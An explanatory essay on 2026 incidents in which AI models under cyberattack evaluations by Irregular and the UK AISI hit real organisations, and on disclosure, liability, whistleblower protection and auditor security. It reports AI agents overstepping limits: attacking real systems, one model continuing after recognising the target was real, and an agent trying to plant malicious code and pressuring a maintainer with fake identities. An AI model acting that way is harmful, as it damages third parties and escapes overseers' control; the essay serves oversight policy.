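Irregular is an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees that tests new models for the biggest developers before release. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains that it typically tells a model to carry out a cyberattack inside a sealed-off simulation. In spring 2026, some of its test machines were mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no access. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ended up attacking real organisations.

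Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Irregular didn't notice. Anthropic found them when it searched 141,006 of its own past test runs, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In the worst one, a model took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

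| Date in 2026 | Who learned or disclosed what |
|---|---|
| April and May | Models attack real organisations during Irregular's tests |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its old test runs and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the victims |
| 28 July | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovers that agents in its own test have targeted real people |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
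| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public about both cases |
| Early August | Meta confirms that its model was involved |
| 18 September | Google's involvement becomes public |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company wouldn't say whether the fault had affected other clients. The fault had affected Google, but the public didn't find out for another six weeks.

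Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August. It blames "human oversight" for the matching name and says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue. Its summary says that Irregular waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not yet commented.

Irregular had a decent reason to wait at first, because the victims needed to hear before the press did. But it says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement, so a fuller statement in August would have helped attackers very little. It could have announced that one fault had affected four clients without naming them. People would have guessed some of the names, which would have embarrassed the clients but posed little danger.

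Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The account left out dates, the total number of incidents, and who would make the improvements. Readers can't work out the number of victims from the developers' statements either, because several models attacked the same site.

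AISI published much more about its own failure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test on 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour. Across 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Before publishing the report, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users involved.

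AISI's candour doesn't excuse how it ran the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had no system designed to monitor the test in real time. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under those conditions. AISI admitted that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough.

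The developers described their own responsibility differently. OpenAI (2026) attributed its incident to a misconfiguration in Irregular's test, but promised to review how it agrees on scope, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers. Anthropic said it and Irregular could both have checked the internet connection and the logs more carefully, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". One of Anthropic's models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, which a faulty connection can't fully explain.

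### What should follow an accident?

An auditor's first duty is to make another accident less likely. The scientists who called in October for an international body also want testers to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. Their letter had 499 signatures when the Greek outlet Infocom reported on it. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. AISI now plans to require its testers to justify internet access each time and to use live monitoring that can block an agent.

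Reading a sample of the logs afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them.

When a test reaches a real organisation, whoever discovers it should tell the victim within a day, even if nobody has settled who was at fault. Anthropic took three days, over a weekend. A victim may have to secure its systems and warn its own customers, and it can't start until it knows. The evaluator and developer should agree in their contract which of them will notify the victim, so that neither waits for the other.

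The evaluator should then publish an incident report, perhaps within two weeks. The report should give the number of incidents and victims, the dates, the models involved, the general cause, and who will make each improvement and by when. It can leave out the victims' names and how the model gained access. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims, and said it would release more when it could.

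Other clients also need to know whether a faulty test environment affected their runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a client should be able to find this out months later, which requires the evaluator to record the configuration it used for each run. The same fault may also have misled the public by distorting published results. For example, a model with unexpected internet access might look up an answer and appear more capable than it is. The evaluator should therefore check its old reports and correct any errors.

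The law requires little of this. California's incident-reporting rules apply to developers and mostly cover events involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, so the theft of a few hundred database rows probably wouldn't count. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits frontier models badly. The European Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but they aren't binding.

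### Who pays for the damage?

Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) says a victim that sued would most likely claim negligence. The victim would have to show that whoever created, tested or deployed the agent failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee, so an evaluator that repeated Irregular's mistake in 2027 would have a much weaker defence.

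Victims might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would be committing a crime, but that it is harder to say whether a crime has occurred when an AI agent does it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that the act requires intent. An evaluator that believed its test was sealed off didn't intend to break into any real system.

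Winning a lawsuit doesn't help a victim much if the evaluator can't pay. Suppose a test does $20 million of damage to a hospital, and the evaluator has $1 million in the bank and $5 million of insurance. The hospital would be left $14 million short. A law could require the developer to pay the hospital in full and let it recover from the evaluator whatever share the evaluator's carelessness had caused. The developer chose the evaluator, supplied the model and has far more money. It would have a good reason to check the evaluator's containment, though it might use its liability as an excuse to control the whole test. Its right to inspect should therefore cover only safety precautions, and the evaluator should still choose the questions and write the findings.

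Insurance would help, but some insurers want to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. If regulators allow the exclusions, an evaluator could hold an expensive policy that doesn't cover the serious accident it is most likely to have.

### When secrecy has to give way

Doctors and accountants also promise confidentiality, and the law has had to decide when they should break it. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who believes, or should believe, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care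 to protect that person.

The Tarasoff rule fits AI only partly, because it usually involves one patient who threatens an identifiable victim, whereas a dangerous model could harm almost anyone. But the case shows why telling an authority may not be enough if the authority does nothing.

Critics of the ruling worried that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and it may have had that effect. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn had increased homicides by about 5%. A broad duty to warn for AI auditors could similarly make engineers stop talking to them. The duty should therefore cover only grave and urgent dangers, and staff should know about it before the first interview.

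American accountants have a more detailed procedure for illegal acts. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, management hasn't dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must give its report to the SEC the next business day, even if it resigns. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what that report says.

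This procedure is a good model for AI because the auditor doesn't have to choose between its contract and its conscience. The main change is the trigger, since a model can be extremely dangerous without anyone having broken a law. A contract or statute could set out these steps:

| Who hears | What triggers the step | What the auditor tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Senior management, the same day | The auditor has good evidence of a danger that could cause serious harm before its report is due | Everything needed to reproduce and fix the problem |
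| The board | Management hasn't contained the danger within two days, or is itself part of the problem | The evidence, and management's reply |
| The regulator | The board hasn't acted within one business day | The evidence, through a secure channel |
| The public | The regulator can't or won't act in time, and a warning would help potential victims more than attackers | What people should do, with no instructions for causing the harm |

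An auditor should be able to skip steps if waiting would probably lead to deaths. It should record its reasons at each step so that an oversight body can later judge whether it panicked or waited too long.

Suppose an auditor finds that an AI agent used by 300 hospitals sometimes changes patients' recorded allergies. The company's managers want to wait three weeks and fix it in the next update, and the board agrees. The regulator has no power to order a faster repair. The auditor should warn the public, because the hospitals can switch the agent off the same day and the warning gives attackers almost no useful information.

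If the auditor had instead found that a certain kind of request made a chatbot give useful help with a biological weapon, a public warning would be much harder to justify, because ordinary people could do little to protect themselves and attackers would start looking for the request. The auditor should keep pressing the regulator, and could alert security agencies and other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

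This procedure needs a regulator that can receive the warning. California's emergency office accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, which would include auditors, but that channel doesn't clearly cover a danger that hasn't yet caused harm.

### Which whistleblower laws protect outsiders?

Most American whistleblower protection depends on employment. California's frontier AI law protects a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Neither that law nor the Illinois Act clearly protects outside evaluators from retaliation by a developer they report.

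American securities law reaches somewhat further. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the whistleblower rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protect employees of a listed company's private contractors. If a frontier developer sold shares to the public, the law might therefore bar its evaluator from punishing an employee who reported that the developer had misled investors. But the developer could still refuse to renew the evaluator's contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would cover independent contractors and reports of serious dangers even if no law has been broken.

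The European Union's whistleblower directive is much better for evaluators. It protects contractors, the people who work for them, and organisations connected with the whistleblower through work. It counts cancelling a contract as a possible form of retaliation. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. But the directive is about breaches of law, so it may not cover a grave danger that no rule forbids.

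### Do safe harbours excuse careless auditors?

According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), speakers at a 2024 workshop wanted AI evaluators to have a safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Deb Raji, who has worked as an auditor, said the lack of protection against retaliation was one of the obstacles to AI audits. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council warned that existing protections for security testing might not cover someone who tests a model for discrimination or harmful answers.

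The tests of 2026 support critics' objection that an evaluator nobody can sue has less reason to check whether its test machines are connected to the internet. If the developer also escapes liability because it relied on an outside expert, the victim gets nothing. To avoid this kind of liability gap, Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors that follow established best practices.

That condition is weaker than it sounds, because established practices can be bad. AISI described its settings, with open internet access and the filters switched off, as "common practice" in the field. If the standard were based on what evaluators usually do, AISI might have qualified for protection. An independent body should write the standard and update it as models improve.

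Limiting whose lawsuits the safe harbour blocks would also help. The safe harbour could stop a developer from suing an auditor that followed the steps for an urgent danger in good faith, even if the auditor turned out to be wrong. But a hospital should still be able to sue an evaluator whose test damaged its systems, because the hospital never agreed to take that risk and letting it sue wouldn't discourage honest reporting.

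Retaliation can also reach the employees auditors rely on. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni and two other safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of the other two, Tomek Korbak, said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

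Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Balesni also feared that the company would use the firings to cut off METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could still make other employees more cautious with evaluators. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to prove. An independent reviewer could examine any dismissal that involved contact with an evaluator and say publicly whether the evidence supported it.

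Evaluators also need the protection from retaliation that they demanded in their open letter in September. A developer that ends an audit early should have to tell the regulator why, and the auditor should be free to tell the public that the audit ended early.

### The auditor's own security

An auditor that asks for a developer's secrets also has to protect them. METR (2026) describes in unusual detail two attacks on its systems, which it disclosed in August. In March, a researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server, and a flaw silently disabled the app's login page. An attacker stole a key and spent three weeks using public models, which would have cost about $600,000. Nobody noticed because METR had free credits and often ran huge tests.

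In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems. During the same period, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model data in a database that outsiders could in principle reach. An independent researcher found the weakness and reported it, and METR believes no attacker exploited it. METR told the affected AI company about the March theft during its response, but told the public only in August, after showing its post to several AI companies and making minor wording changes. An auditor that wants developers to disclose incidents promptly should probably disclose its own faster.

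The March theft shows why device rules matter even for staff who handle nothing secret. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its passwords or data on outside devices, and researchers now need a security review before releasing an app publicly. It has also hired a head of security and added spending alerts where possible. Auditors should use dedicated computers for the most sensitive evidence, and no one should be able to copy the files without a second person involved.

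Auditors should also vet staff before giving them access, by checking their identity, past employment and financial interests. An employee who owns shares in a rival developer, for example, has a conflict of interest. Stricter checks, such as government security clearances, make sense for work on weapons, but requiring them for all audit work would exclude many foreign researchers from a field that already has too few specialists.

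Even a vetted employee will remember a training method she saw last month, so an auditor could keep her off a rival's audit for six months or a year while other staff work for both companies. It would be harder to stop her from taking a job with the rival, because California, where several frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. She would still have to keep the first company's secrets, and limits like METR's on what each employee can see would reduce how much she could take with her.
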